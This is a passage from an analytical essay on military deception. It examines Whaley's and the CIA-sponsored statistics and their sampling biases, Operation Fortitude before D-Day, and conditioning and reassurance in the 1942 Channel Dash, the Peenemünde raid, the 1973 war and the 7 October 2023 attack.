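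The formula assumes that the defender considers every site equally likely and can protect only one. If he can protect $k$ sites, the attacker's chance falls to $(n-k)/n$. The defender could also divide his force among all the sites, so that the attacker meets part of it wherever he strikes. Whaley considered this sensible only when survival was at stake and the defender was $n$ times as strong as the attacker.

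In a misdirection with two sites, the attacker persuades the defender to guard one and attacks the other. His chance of success is the probability that the defender is persuaded. This can approach certainty, whereas ambiguity deception would need an unrealistic number of threats to do the same. But if the probability is below two-thirds, the attacker would do better to threaten three sites equally credibly.

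Misdirection between two sites also does particular harm to the attacker when it fails, because a defender who rejects the false site has only the real one left. Whaley therefore recommended threatening a third site. If the defender has a 60 percent chance of believing the false site is the target, an attacker with two sites succeeds 60 percent of the time. With three, a defender who rejects the false site still has to guess between the other two, so the attacker also succeeds in half of the remaining 40 percent of cases, for a total of 80 percent. This works only if the extra threat doesn't make the false site less convincing.

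The two types make different demands on the deceiver. Ambiguity deception requires several threats that are plausible and serious enough that the target can't ignore any of them. The deceiver must keep them all credible until he attacks, although his preparations will tend to reveal which one is real. He doesn't have to know which threat the target finds most convincing, and he benefits if the target delays a decision to wait for better information.

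To misdirect a target, a deceiver needs to know a good deal about what the target already believes and keep his story consistent across many channels. The target also has to be willing to stake nearly everything on one answer. Daniel and Herbig point out that prudent commanders seldom do this, and therefore expect pure misdirection to be rare. A plan that begins as misdirection often turns into ambiguity when the target hesitates or prepares for other possibilities.

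Stalin in 1941 came unusually close to being the ideal victim of deception. The Germans presented their build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain, and they exploited his belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. According to Whaley, this made him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

### 123 surprises in 131 deceptions

The figures most often cited to support these ideas come from *Deception Maxims*, a CIA-sponsored study from 1980. It used data on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973. Deception played a part in 131 of them, and surprise followed in 123 of those 131.

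| Deception plan | Engagements | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched what the victim already believed | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not match | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 131 | 123 | 94% |

The US Army manual cites these data as evidence for Magruder's principle and also takes figures on false alarms from the study. The difference between the first two rows favours the principle, but it depends on eight failures, four in each group. If the researchers had classified two of the four failures in the smaller group as surprises, surprises would have made up 90 percent of that group.

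In these data, attempts to change a target's mind succeeded 81 percent of the time, which also fits poorly with Heuer's argument that a target's habits of thought protect him against such attempts. Planners may have tried them only when they had unusually good material, or the protection may be weaker than Heuer believed. The data may also overrepresent successes of every kind.

Whaley's earlier figures are similar. His main list covers cases of strategic surprise or deception, which affected a whole war or campaign rather than a single battle. Of the 67 cases he tabulated, 49 involved both surprise and deception, 11 only surprise and 7 only deception. Surprise therefore accompanied deception in 49 of the 56 cases of deception, or 88 percent. Heuer quotes a slightly higher success rate from Whaley's work, 91 percent, and reports that 79 percent of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions.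 But Whaley and the CIA-sponsored researchers covered nearly the same wars, and many of the same battles probably appear in both collections, so Whaley's figures only weakly confirm the CIA-sponsored ones.

### Ten captured plans

Whaley describes ten cases in which detailed military plans reached an enemy before an attack. Five of the plans were forged and five were genuine. The armies that received them believed all five forgeries and rejected four of the five genuine plans, so they judged only one of the ten correctly. Tossing a coin would probably have given the right answer for about half.

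Daniel and Herbig suggest that a genuine leak can seem too good to be true because a forger works hard to make the loss of valuable papers look plausible, while nobody does this for papers that really are lost. The US Army manual gives an example from early in the Second World War, when a German aircraft carrying officers with plans for an attack on the Netherlands and Belgium lost its way and made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers tried unsuccessfully to burn the plans. According to the manual, the Belgians thought the Germans could not be so careless and took the papers for a trick. The manual's account of the Alam el Halfa map is uncritical, so its account of the events in Belgium may also be too simple.

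Heuer thought people see deception too often as well as too rarely. Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look planned, when the real cause may be an accident or a misunderstood order. People also remember famous tricks easily and are quick to believe an enemy is devious. A suspicion of deception is hard to disprove, since an analyst can explain any contrary evidence as part of the trick. When President Sadat of Egypt announced in November 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that he was most likely covering preparations for an attack. He made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

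An army that becomes more suspicious may therefore reject more forgeries, but it will also reject more genuine information. Whaley's ten cases illustrate this problem, but they can't show how common either mistake is. He looked for cases of surprise and deception. An enemy that captures a genuine plan, believes it and prepares for the attack is usually not surprised, so Whaley would have been less likely to come across the case. A collection made this way would contain mostly rejected genuine plans even if armies usually believed the genuine plans they captured.

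### How the cases got onto the lists

The same problem affects the larger numbers. Both collections are convenience samples, made up of cases researchers could find rather than a random selection. Whaley included every strategic case "known to me" of surprise, deception or both. A successful deception usually surprises an army and gives historians a story they want to tell. If the enemy never notices a deception, or sees through it and does nothing unusual, there may be no record outside the deceiver's own files.

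Whaley's method probably added to the imbalance. In the introduction to the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, he recalled that only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but searching harder for deception where there was surprise means finding the two together more often, even if neither affects the other.

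The CIA-sponsored data also contain only episodes that ended in battle. Leaving out bluffs that persuaded an enemy not to fight makes deception look less effective, while leaving out attacks that commanders cancelled because the enemy had discovered the deception makes it look more effective. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind there were.

Heuer recognised this sort of error in Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. Ben-Zvi found that in every case the victim had received specific warnings and discounted them because they contradicted its general assumptions. He concluded that intelligence staffs should give such warnings more weight. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had left out the occasions when staffs ignored alarming signs and were right, because no attack came. Whaley's cases are open to a very similar objection,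 yet in the same article Heuer treated Whaley's success rate as confirmation of his own theory.

Another difficulty is that surprise counts as success in both sets of figures. Daniel and Herbig go one step beyond "see, think, do" and argue that a deception should be judged by whether the deceiver benefits from what the target does. They add that writers often credit a deception that has only changed the target's beliefs. The German attack in the Ardennes in December 1944, which is on Whaley's list, surprised the Americans, but Germany still lost the battle.

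It is also hard to know whether the victim's preconceptions were a separate factor. An army that is surprised must have been expecting something else. A historian who knows about the surprise can nearly always find that expectation in the records, and any deception consistent with it will look as if the planners designed it to fit. This could explain part of the difference between 96 and 81 percent.

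None of these figures shows that deception caused the surprise. Whaley named other causes, including secrecy and the victim's mistaken expectations and inability to respond in time. In his data, 53 percent of surprise attacks began between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 24 percent of attacks that achieved no surprise. Among his smaller, tactical examples, 19 of the 44 surprises happened without any known deception. Commanders who plan a deception probably also take more care over secrecy and timing, so some of the surprise attributed to deception may be the result of good planning in general.

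Magruder's principle, that it is easier to reinforce an opponent's existing belief than to change it, makes it even harder to tell whether deception caused a decision, because the opponent might have made the same decision anyway. Reflexive control's advice to exploit an opponent's existing inclinations raises the same problem. Daniel and Herbig conclude that it is usually impossible to tell precisely how much deception influenced a decision. They have the same difficulty with ambiguity deception, because an enemy who hesitated among five possibilities might also have hesitated between the two he had thought of himself.

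Even deciding what happened in a single case takes judgement. Whaley describes the British as thoroughly deceived by Germany's pretence that it still planned to carry out Sea Lion, but the US Army manual lists Shark and Harpoon, two 1941 operations that were part of such a pretence, among its examples of failure. Whaley's tactical examples also include Alam el Halfa, with its doubtful map. A table records cases like these as definite entries, so the percentages don't reflect the uncertainty.

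### A random sample

In *Military Deception in Focus*, published in the summer of 2025, Skeffington, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, looked for deception in a random sample of 40 historical battles. He found it in 30 to 53 percent of them. Earlier estimates, which used different methods, had been above 80 percent.

Whaley's list shows how a figure above 80 percent can arise. Deception occurred in 56 of his 67 strategic cases, or 84 percent, but that list included only cases that involved surprise or deception. He also collected 47 tactical examples, 28 of them with deception, and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. Including these lowers the share to 84 of 167, or 50 percent. This falls within Skeffington's range only by coincidence, because the share would have been much lower if Whaley had collected twice as many ordinary operations.

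A random sample is a better way to find out how common deception is, but with only 40 battles, another sample of the same size could easily give a result ten percentage points higher or lower. Random sampling also misses deceptions that left no trace, so the true share may be higher than Skeffington found.

His result is about how often armies used deception, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that surprise follows deception 94 percent of the time. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a representative sample of attempts, including those the enemy ignored. The best source would be the files of the organisations that planned the deceptions, because they contain records of each one from the day somebody proposed it, whatever happened afterwards. Armies may still be right to use deception if the true rate is far below 94 percent, because an army gives up little to build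 a few dummy vehicles and send some false radio traffic, compared with what it loses in a failed attack.

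## How did the Allies mislead Germany about the Normandy landings?

Fortitude, the operation to deceive Germany about the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944, is easier to check than most deceptions. Its planners wrote down their aim beforehand, and MI5, the British security service, kept the messages its double agents sent. The Allies also read German signals at the time and captured German files later. Historians still disagree about how much difference Fortitude made.

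### The plan of January 1944

Fortitude was part of a wider plan called Bodyguard, dated 20 January 1944. According to *What's the context* (2014), an article by British government historians, the planners wanted Germany to put its forces where they would interfere least with the landings in France. Fortitude North was meant to keep German troops in Norway by threatening an invasion from Scotland. Fortitude South was meant to keep others at the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England.

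The southern story was meant to convince the Germans before 6 June that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais. After the Normandy landings began, it was meant to convince them that these were a diversion and the main landing was still to come. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a US Air Force staff college paper based partly on histories by two of the British participants, puts the imaginary landing 45 days after the real one.

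*Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998) points out that Hitler, his operations chief Alfred Jodl and Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, had all said they expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais. The Pas de Calais offered the shortest crossing and the most direct route to Germany. Hitler also worried about Norway, which he called the war's "zone of destiny". Both halves of Fortitude therefore followed Magruder's principle of reinforcing what the target already believes.

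Bacon classes Fortitude North as ambiguity deception and Fortitude South as misdirection. Before the landing, Fortitude South did have to make the Germans think the wrong place was the more likely target. After the landing, it only had to keep them in doubt, because a commander who thinks a second landing is quite likely but not certain still has a good reason to keep troops on the coast.

### Germany's spies in Britain

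The planners' best channel was Germany's spy network. Britain gained control of it through Arthur Owens, a Welsh businessman in contact with the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. MI5 arrested him when war broke out, and he offered to radio the Germans under its supervision. The Abwehr then told new spies to contact those already in Britain, which led MI5 to them. Tavares writes that of the 21 spies sent ahead of Germany's planned invasion, 20 surrendered or were caught and the other killed himself.

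From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, chaired by the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, decided what the double agents could tell the Germans. It was called Twenty because the Roman numeral XX is also a double cross. BBC's *Double cross* says the committee ran about four dozen agents, while Bacon says more than 120 but doesn't explain whom he counts.

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the British turned him away several times in 1941, so he persuaded the Abwehr to send him to London as a spy. He went to Lisbon instead and made up reports with the help of a guidebook to England. British codebreakers later learned that German submarines were preparing to attack a convoy he had invented. In April 1942 the British brought him to London, where he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents.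 The two men wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. If a report turned out to be wrong, Pujol could blame a sub-agent, and MI5 could pretend to arrest any sub-agent who had become inconvenient.

The Germans had to find Garbo useful without learning anything that could hurt the Allies. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his imaginary agents reported in a letter that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The convoy was real, but MI5 made sure the letter had an early postmark and arrived too late to be useful. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent".

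The Germans came to trust his judgment. In September 1941 his handler had told him to "abstain from personal observations" and stick to facts. By May 1944 the Germans were letting him decide which questions to give his agents. They were now ready to accept his opinion about Allied strategy, and Fortitude would depend on this.

### The agent the Germans would not disbelieve

Heuer cites Masterman's example of a double agent whom the British tried and failed to discredit. This agent was evidently the one codenamed Scruffy in the BBC account. The Abwehr went on using him, and MI5 had to abandon the case.

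Heuer blames ordinary habits of thought, but T. A. Robertson, the head of MI5's double-agent section, came to suspect that some of his German counterparts knew their agents were false and chose to ignore it. An officer who exposed his own agent would lose his source and perhaps a comfortable post abroad. One Abwehr officer told interrogators after the war that an agent controlled by the enemy was better than none.

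If Robertson was right, the British hadn't fooled every officer in the chain, but the false reports still reached superiors who trusted them. That would also limit Heuer's remedies, because teaching an officer to test rival explanations won't help much if he already knows the answer and would lose his job for reporting it.

### An army group that did not exist

To appear to threaten the Pas de Calais, the Allies invented the First United States Army Group, supposedly waiting across the Channel in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, whom the Germans rated very highly. According to MI5, the group had 11 non-existent divisions and 150,000 men, though the Allies also pretended that some real divisions were in the area.

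From 24 April 1944, a small signals team imitated the army group's radio traffic. The team sent some messages in cipher and others in plain language, as real divisions preparing to invade would have done (Eisenhower Foundation, 2025). When real units left for their embarkation ports, they stopped transmitting, and a few operators stayed behind to send messages in their place. The Allies also set out dummy landing craft in case German aircraft got through to photograph the coast.

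The double agents told the same story. In late April Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, when one was still in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. A few days later Brutus, a Polish officer also working for MI5, reported the same move. The Abwehr took this as independent confirmation, but the same British organisation had approved both reports.

According to Bacon, Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the German armies on the Channel coast, found it odd that German aircraft could fly over Patton's supposed army group quite easily while the air defences over southern England were almost impenetrable. The Germans still believed the army group existed.

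The Germans also overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain. Tavares gives their January 1944 estimate as 55, when the real number was 37, and their May estimate as 79, when it was 52. Bacon attributes the May error mainly to Patton's army group. But the Germans were already counting 18 divisions too many in January, before Fortitude could have had much effect, and the error grew by only nine divisions by May. The failed 1943 plan Cockade had left them believing there were 51 divisions when there were 17.

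German analysts may also have inflated their own figures. In *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, an anonymous forum discussion, a user called Tidewater repeats, without a source, a story that the analysts doubled their figures because they expected a rival service to halve them.

### Reading the replies

Garbo sent his reports by radio to the Abwehr in Madrid, which enciphered them on an Enigma machine and radioed them to Berlin. The Germans thought Enigma was unbreakable, but British codebreakers had been reading the Abwehr's Enigma traffic since December 1941 and its hand ciphers since January 1940. Intelligence from high-grade German signals was known as Ultra.

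This let the British compare what they had written with what Madrid passed on. They could also find out which agents the Germans trusted and adjust the story to fit German beliefs. For example, decrypts showed that the Germans thought there was a British army in the north, along with an American corps, so Garbo's agents reported an army headquarters in Edinburgh. The Abwehr's questions to its agents also showed what it didn't know.

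BBC News' *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* published a decrypt in which Madrid forwards Garbo's most famous message to Berlin. The decrypt proves that the message had reached Berlin, though the article treats it as proof that the Germans had accepted the story. Receiving the message is only the first step in the American manuals' scheme of "see, think, do", and the British had to look for evidence of the other two in later German assessments and troop movements.

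### The message after D-Day

The Allied supreme commander let Garbo warn the Germans of the invasion a few hours before it began, too late for them to use the warning. Garbo told Madrid to listen at 3 a.m. on 6 June. MI5 says the German operator missed the appointment, but Tavares says Madrid received the message and did not forward it until 6.08 a.m. The Germans still credited Garbo with the warning, and he complained bitterly about their negligence.

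Two days later, Hitler released the 1st SS Panzer Division, a strong armoured unit in Belgium, to go to Normandy. That night Garbo sent a very long message, saying he had consulted his agents. He reported that large forces were still in south-east England, that the Normandy landing was "a diversionary maneuver designed to draw off enemy reserves", and that the next attack would probably come at the Pas de Calais.

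Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes Joshua Levine as saying that the message took two hours and two minutes to send. This was dangerously long for a spy to stay on the air, and the Germans might have wondered why the British hadn't found him.

According to Tavares, Jodl gave Hitler the report by 10 p.m. on 9 June, and Hitler had cancelled the division's move by 7.30 the next morning. Bacon writes instead that Hitler ordered the whole Fifteenth Army, which held the Pas de Calais, to Normandy on 9 June and reversed the order on the 11th.

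The timing fits the view that Garbo changed Hitler's mind, but Hitler had other reports that pointed the same way. Brutus sent one that night, quoting Patton as saying it was time to begin operations around Calais. Another came from an Abwehr man in Stockholm, codenamed Josephine, who had reached the same conclusion through his own Swedish contacts. The British did not control him, so the planners were lucky that his report supported their story at such an important moment. A second German agent in Stockholm predicted landings in Norway and Denmark.

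There is better evidence that Garbo influenced Rundstedt. FAS's *Fortitude South*, a US Army intelligence text, notes that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German high command. This means the men making the decisions discussed the reports, although Rundstedt may have cited them because they supported what he already thought.

### Norway

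For Fortitude North, the Allies invented a British Fourth Army in Scotland. Bacon puts it at eight divisions and 250,000 men, at least some of whom were real. Five of Garbo's sub-agents reported on it from Scotland and Northern Ireland, and one real division trained with mountaineering equipment, which fit the story. Brutus described the badges of units that didn't exist. The Abwehr responded by asking anxiously about possible landings in Denmark and southern Sweden.

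The Germans kept 12 divisions in Norway, and Bacon concludes that Fortitude North "did its job". Tavares calls it at least a partial success, but reports that the German army's radio reconnaissance units in Norway had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians. They therefore missed much of the elaborate radio traffic that the Allies sent from Scotland for them to hear.

Hitler also had his own reasons for keeping troops in Norway. Jodl said after the war that Hitler had always feared an Allied invasion of Scandinavia, and that 150,000 of the 250,000 troops in Norway were insurance against it. Bacon's own figures show 12 German divisions there in 1943 as well, before Fortitude began. The garrison might have been the same size even if the deception had failed completely.

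Selnes, a researcher quoted in Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts*, still gives Allied trickery much of the credit. She points out that Germany had far more soldiers in Norway than it needed to occupy the country. This shows that Hitler expected an attack, but he could have expected one without Fortitude. The agents' reports did reach the Germans, so they may have strengthened his fear a little.

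Norway shows how even excellent feedback can mislead. The Allies could learn from decrypts that a report had reached Berlin and that the German divisions in Norway hadn't moved. They could not easily learn why the divisions had stayed, and it was tempting to credit their own deception.

### What made it possible

Bacon compares six Allied deceptions and gives seven reasons for their success. Four of them do most to explain Fortitude:

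- **Control of the channels.** The British ran Germany's spies in Britain, and Allied fighters kept most of its reconnaissance aircraft away. Apart from agents like Josephine in neutral countries, the Germans had to rely on radio interception, which the Allies could also feed.
- **Feedback.** Ultra let the British drop a story the Germans doubted and develop one they believed.
- **Central direction.** A staff called the London Controlling Section, founded in 1941, brought together the double agents, the decrypts and the real military plans. Without it, one agent could easily have contradicted another or given away a real operation.
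- **Time.** The Allies had four and a half months between the Bodyguard plan and the landing, and MI5 had spent two years building up Garbo.

Bacon also credits secrecy, skilful execution and keeping deception subordinate to the military aim. The British already controlled Germany's spies and read Enigma in 1943, when Operation Cockade failed, so those two advantages weren't enough by themselves.

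Germany's own failings also helped the deception. Its intelligence services competed with one another, and no central body compared their reports properly. One service absorbed another, the Abwehr, just as the invasion began.

### How much did Fortitude change?

Michael Howard, a British historian of wartime deception, thought Fortitude was perhaps the most successful deception in the history of war, according to Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*. But Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that other factors contributed at least as much to victory in Normandy and that the Allies could have won without Fortitude, according to the publisher's description in OverDrive's *D-Day Deception*.

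Before the landing, the deception had mixed results. Tidewater summarises an article by Craig Bickell, who found that Rommel moved powerful units closer to the real beaches in May, including the 21st Panzer Division, which went to Caen, just behind the British landing area. But the date surprised the Germans. On 5 June Rundstedt reported that an invasion was not imminent. The Allies had encouraged this belief by sending an actor who looked like General Montgomery, the commander of the landing force, to Gibraltar. The Germans' failure to detect the fleet also contributed to the surprise, so it is hard to say how much the actor added.

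The case that Fortitude worked depends mainly on the weeks after 6 June, and even those who make it give different figures for the German forces held back.

| Account | Forces kept from Normandy | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Tavares | Seven divisions at the Pas de Calais | No end date |
| Bacon | Fifteenth Army, with 19 divisions in Belgium and Holland in all | Until 25 July |
| MI5 | Two armoured and 19 infantry divisions | Throughout July and August |
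| Tidewater, summarising Bickell | Two armoured divisions and most of the infantry | Armour until 17 June and 18 July; fear of a second landing gone by August |

MI5 makes the largest claim, and it is describing its own agent's achievement. Its dates are also hard to reconcile with Bickell's finding that by August the Germans had stopped expecting a second landing. All four accounts count the divisions that stayed away from Normandy, but some of those divisions might have stayed away even without the deception.

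HistoryNet summarises Barbier's two arguments that the deception had a small effect. The Germans already expected the main attack at the Pas de Calais, and Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy quickly anyway.

The bombing argument is strong, but the deception still had some effect. In Bickell's account, Hitler released the 1st SS Panzer Division again on 17 June and it reached Normandy on the 25th. If the journey had taken the same eight days after the first release, the division would have arrived around 16 June. The cancellation of the first order therefore delayed the division by about nine days, on top of the delay from bombing. The bombing was also partly tied to the deception. The Allies bombed the Pas de Calais more heavily than Normandy to suggest they would land there, and their attacks on the bridges over the Seine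 could look like preparations for a landing on either side of the river.

Barbier's point about existing beliefs explains the German dispositions on 5 June better than those at the end of the month. A large landing in Normandy was strong evidence that the Germans had been wrong about the place, so they needed a reason to keep expecting another landing. That reason didn't require an inflated count of Allied divisions, because the Allies landed about eight on the first day and even an accurate estimate of 52 would have left 44 in Britain. Fortitude's contribution was a separate army group, under a famous general, that appeared to be waiting opposite Calais.

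Fortitude probably prolonged a mistake that the Germans had made on their own. The delay to the 1st SS Panzer Division is the best-documented result, and Fortitude may also have kept the 116th Panzer Division away from Normandy for several weeks longer. Nobody can separate Fortitude's effect on the infantry from the effects of German caution and wrecked railways.

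## How do repetition and reassurance lower an opponent's guard?

Fortitude relied on captured spies and decrypted signals, which few attackers have, but *conditioning* requires much less. The attacker repeats a harmless event, such as a troop exercise, until the target stops reacting to it, and then makes the real attack look like another repetition. He doesn't have to control any of the target's channels, because the exercises are real and will look real to every spy and aircraft that observes them. Extra channels, which make deception harder according to Jones's lemma, therefore give the target little protection until the last repetition.

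Reassurance works in a similar way. The attacker acts for months or years as if it doesn't want a fight, and lets the target conclude that there won't be one.

### Radar noise and flights to Berlin

In early 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen*, were at Brest in western France, and Hitler wanted them back in Germany. The short route through the English Channel passed British coastal radar. German transmitters could jam the radar with electronic noise, but a sudden burst would have warned the British. According to Byford's article *‘Executive Fuller!’* in the Royal Air Force's journal, the German air force's head of communications therefore increased the length and strength of the jamming a little at a time over two weeks. When the ships made the passage on 12 February, the jamming hid them from most of the radar operators. Some British watch officers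 had found the noise suspicious, but colleagues dismissed them as scaremongers.

If the jamming grew by 10 percent a day, an operator who compared each day with the one before would notice little change, but after two weeks the noise would be nearly four times as strong. Heuer describes a related habit called anchoring, in which people start from a first estimate and adjust it too little as new information arrives.

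It is unclear how long the Germans took to build up the jamming. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) says it began in early February and grew slowly, but the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says it built up over only three days.

The jamming also explains only a small part of the German success. The ships left Brest at 9.15 p.m. and didn't come within range of the coastal radar until about eight the next morning. British fighter pilots spotted them at 10.42, so the jamming can account for less than three of the thirteen and a half hours they went unseen. During the night they had passed three lines of patrol aircraft. One line was empty because its aircraft had returned damaged and the replacements wouldn't work, the aircraft on the second had a broken radar, and the one on the third left early because staff at its base feared fog. The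 British had also expected the Germans to pass through the Channel in the dark.

One newer radar near Dover tracked the ships through the jamming, but the British at first took them for rescue aircraft. Bill Igoe, a fighter controller who came on duty that morning, questioned that explanation because they were moving at 25 knots, much too slow for an aircraft and too fast for a cargo convoy. He raised the alarm.

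The British had also lowered their guard without any German prompting. On 4 February, Bomber Command put 300 bombers on two hours' notice to attack the ships, which meant suspending major raids on Germany. Four days later, its acting commander tried to have the bombers released, but the Admiralty refused because it was sure the ships were about to leave. According to Byford, the commander withdrew 200 of the bombers anyway, put the rest on four hours' notice and told neither the navy nor the rest of the air force. An alert ties up forces that commanders want for other things, so many alerts will lapse even if the enemy does nothing.

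In August 1943 the British used conditioning against Germany. Before they bombed Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre on the Baltic coast, they sent a few fast, light Mosquito bombers to Berlin night after night. The defenders got used to small numbers of aircraft passing on their way to Berlin. On the night of 17 August, eight Mosquitoes again flew to Berlin and drew 203 German fighters, while nearly 600 heavy bombers headed for Peenemünde.

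The first two of the three waves of bombers met little resistance, according to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra*. By the third, the Germans had realised that the raid on Berlin, which had delayed their response, was a feint. Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* reports that the British lost 40 bombers, 29 of them in that last wave.

The earlier flights may not fully explain even that. The Mosquitoes also dropped material that confused German radar, and British bombers had devastated Hamburg only a few weeks before. German controllers might well have sent everything they had to defend Berlin without the earlier flights.

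### Egypt and Syria, October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal, and Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights. The Egyptian army had exercised along the canal for years. Its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, later wrote that the army had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973 alone. The preparations for war looked like the usual autumn exercise, and two days before the attack Egypt announced that it was releasing some of the reservists. Most Egyptian soldiers didn't learn that they were going to war until the day of the attack, so even a well-placed spy among them could have honestly reported that it was an exercise.

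Israel had already had a false alarm that year. In the spring it received warnings that Egypt would attack in May, and its chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made Zeira look right and the preparations wasteful. When he gave the same judgement in the autumn, it carried more weight.

Egypt may not have intended the May alarm as a trick, since some historians think President Sadat planned to attack that spring and then put it off. If so, the warnings were accurate when the Israelis received them, but they still reduced Israel's trust in later warnings.

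The exercises would have achieved much less without a belief that Israel had formed for itself. An official commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed much of the failure on what Israelis call "the concept". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The concept came from good intelligence about what Egypt's leaders thought, and at first it was correct. But in late 1972 Sadat decided on a smaller war that didn't require those aircraft. His army would cross the canal, take a narrow strip of land and stay under the protection of ground-based anti-aircraft missiles.

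Israeli intelligence explained Syria's build-up separately. Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in a single battle in September, so the build-up could be a precaution against another Israeli attack. Each explanation was reasonable, but both could be true only if two of Israel's neighbours had massed their armies at the same time for unrelated and harmless reasons.

In early October a young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior didn't pass the report on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could not explain. Israel ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning of the 6th, after a spy warned that war would begin that day, and the attack started at about two in the afternoon.

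Egypt planned the exercises, the secrecy and the show of sending reservists home. But the attack was protected more by the concept, the Israeli belief that Egypt could not fight yet, which Egypt had not planned. The exercises gave Israeli analysts a harmless explanation for the troops on the canal, but analysts who held that belief would probably have found another explanation without them.

### Hamas before 7 October 2023

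Almost exactly fifty years later, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. They and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Before its attack on Israel in October 2023, Hamas relied mainly on reassurance. It had fought Israel for eleven days in May 2021, but it stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. It also sought permits for Gazans to work in Israel, and by 2023 about 18,000 had them. All this made Hamas look like a government with something to lose. The day after the attack, Ali Baraka, a Hamas official, told Russian television that Hamas had made Israel think it was busy governing Gaza.

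Minutes of Hamas leaders' meetings from before the attack also describe the plan, and are stronger evidence of it than a boast made afterwards. The Israeli military seized the minutes, and The New York Times reported on them in October 2024. From January 2022 the leaders discussed avoiding smaller clashes so that Israel would believe they wanted calm while they prepared what they called the "big project". They first hoped to attack in autumn 2022, but delayed, partly to seek support from Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Few of the deceptions in Whaley's collection have such direct evidence of what the deceiver wanted the victim to think.

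Hamas made much less effort to hide its training. Its fighters practised attacks on mock Israeli positions, sometimes within sight of the border, and it published films of them. Israeli lookouts reported the drills, but their superiors tended to treat them as routine or as a show for the public. More than a year before the attack, Israel had also obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, which officers judged to be beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a recent exercise closely followed the plan, and a colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. This is similar to Whaley's cases in which an enemy obtained genuine plans but didn't believe them.

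The Israeli military published the main results of its own inquiries in February 2025. The investigators found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a large war, that economic benefits would help keep it quiet, and that there would be clear warning if this changed. The military had prepared for raids through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had planned about sixty routes. The night before the attack, officers noticed several unusual signs, including Israeli SIM cards that Hamas members had switched on in Gaza, but found a harmless explanation for each.

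The Israeli army was investigating itself in these inquiries, so it had reasons to be lenient. The inquiries did not cover the government's decisions, and in November 2025 a panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman judged several of the inquiries inadequate. But the army put most of the blame on Israeli assumptions, and that finding is more believable because it would have been easier to blame a brilliant enemy deception.

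Hamas planned to look deterred. This convinced the Israelis because it fit their own theory that Hamas was deterred, which they still believed even when they had its attack plan. They should have expected a quiet border whether Hamas was deterred or preparing to attack, so the quiet was poor evidence for either.

### Do false alarms lead to surprise?

*Deception Maxims*, the CIA-sponsored study of 1980, also found that attackers achieved surprise in 92 percent of cases in which the victim had already had false alerts, compared with 67 percent of cases without them.

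This supports the idea that false alarms lower a victim's guard, but the real difference may be smaller, because historians have more reason to search the records for earlier alerts when an attack was a surprise than when everyone saw it coming. Every case in the data ended in battle, so a defender can't use the figures to estimate how much danger he is in after a false alarm.

The figures also do not show that attackers arranged the alarms. Between November 1939 and May 1940, Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the west, often because of the weather. Hans Oster, a German officer who opposed him, secretly passed each new date to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Dutch commanders lost more faith in the source each time a date passed without an attack, and they still had doubts when Oster gave the right date in May, though no German planner had been trying to condition them. If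 Sadat really postponed an attack in the spring of 1973, Israel's false alarm arose in the same way.

Learning from false alarms is reasonable. Suppose an army has watched twenty exercises across the border and none has led to an attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5 percent, that the next one will lead to an attack. The rule assumes that the next exercise resembles the earlier ones. That is often a fair assumption for weather or machinery, but here the opponent decides which exercise will be different. A 5 percent chance may also justify an expensive alert if the attack would be a disaster.

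### When to use an asset that works once

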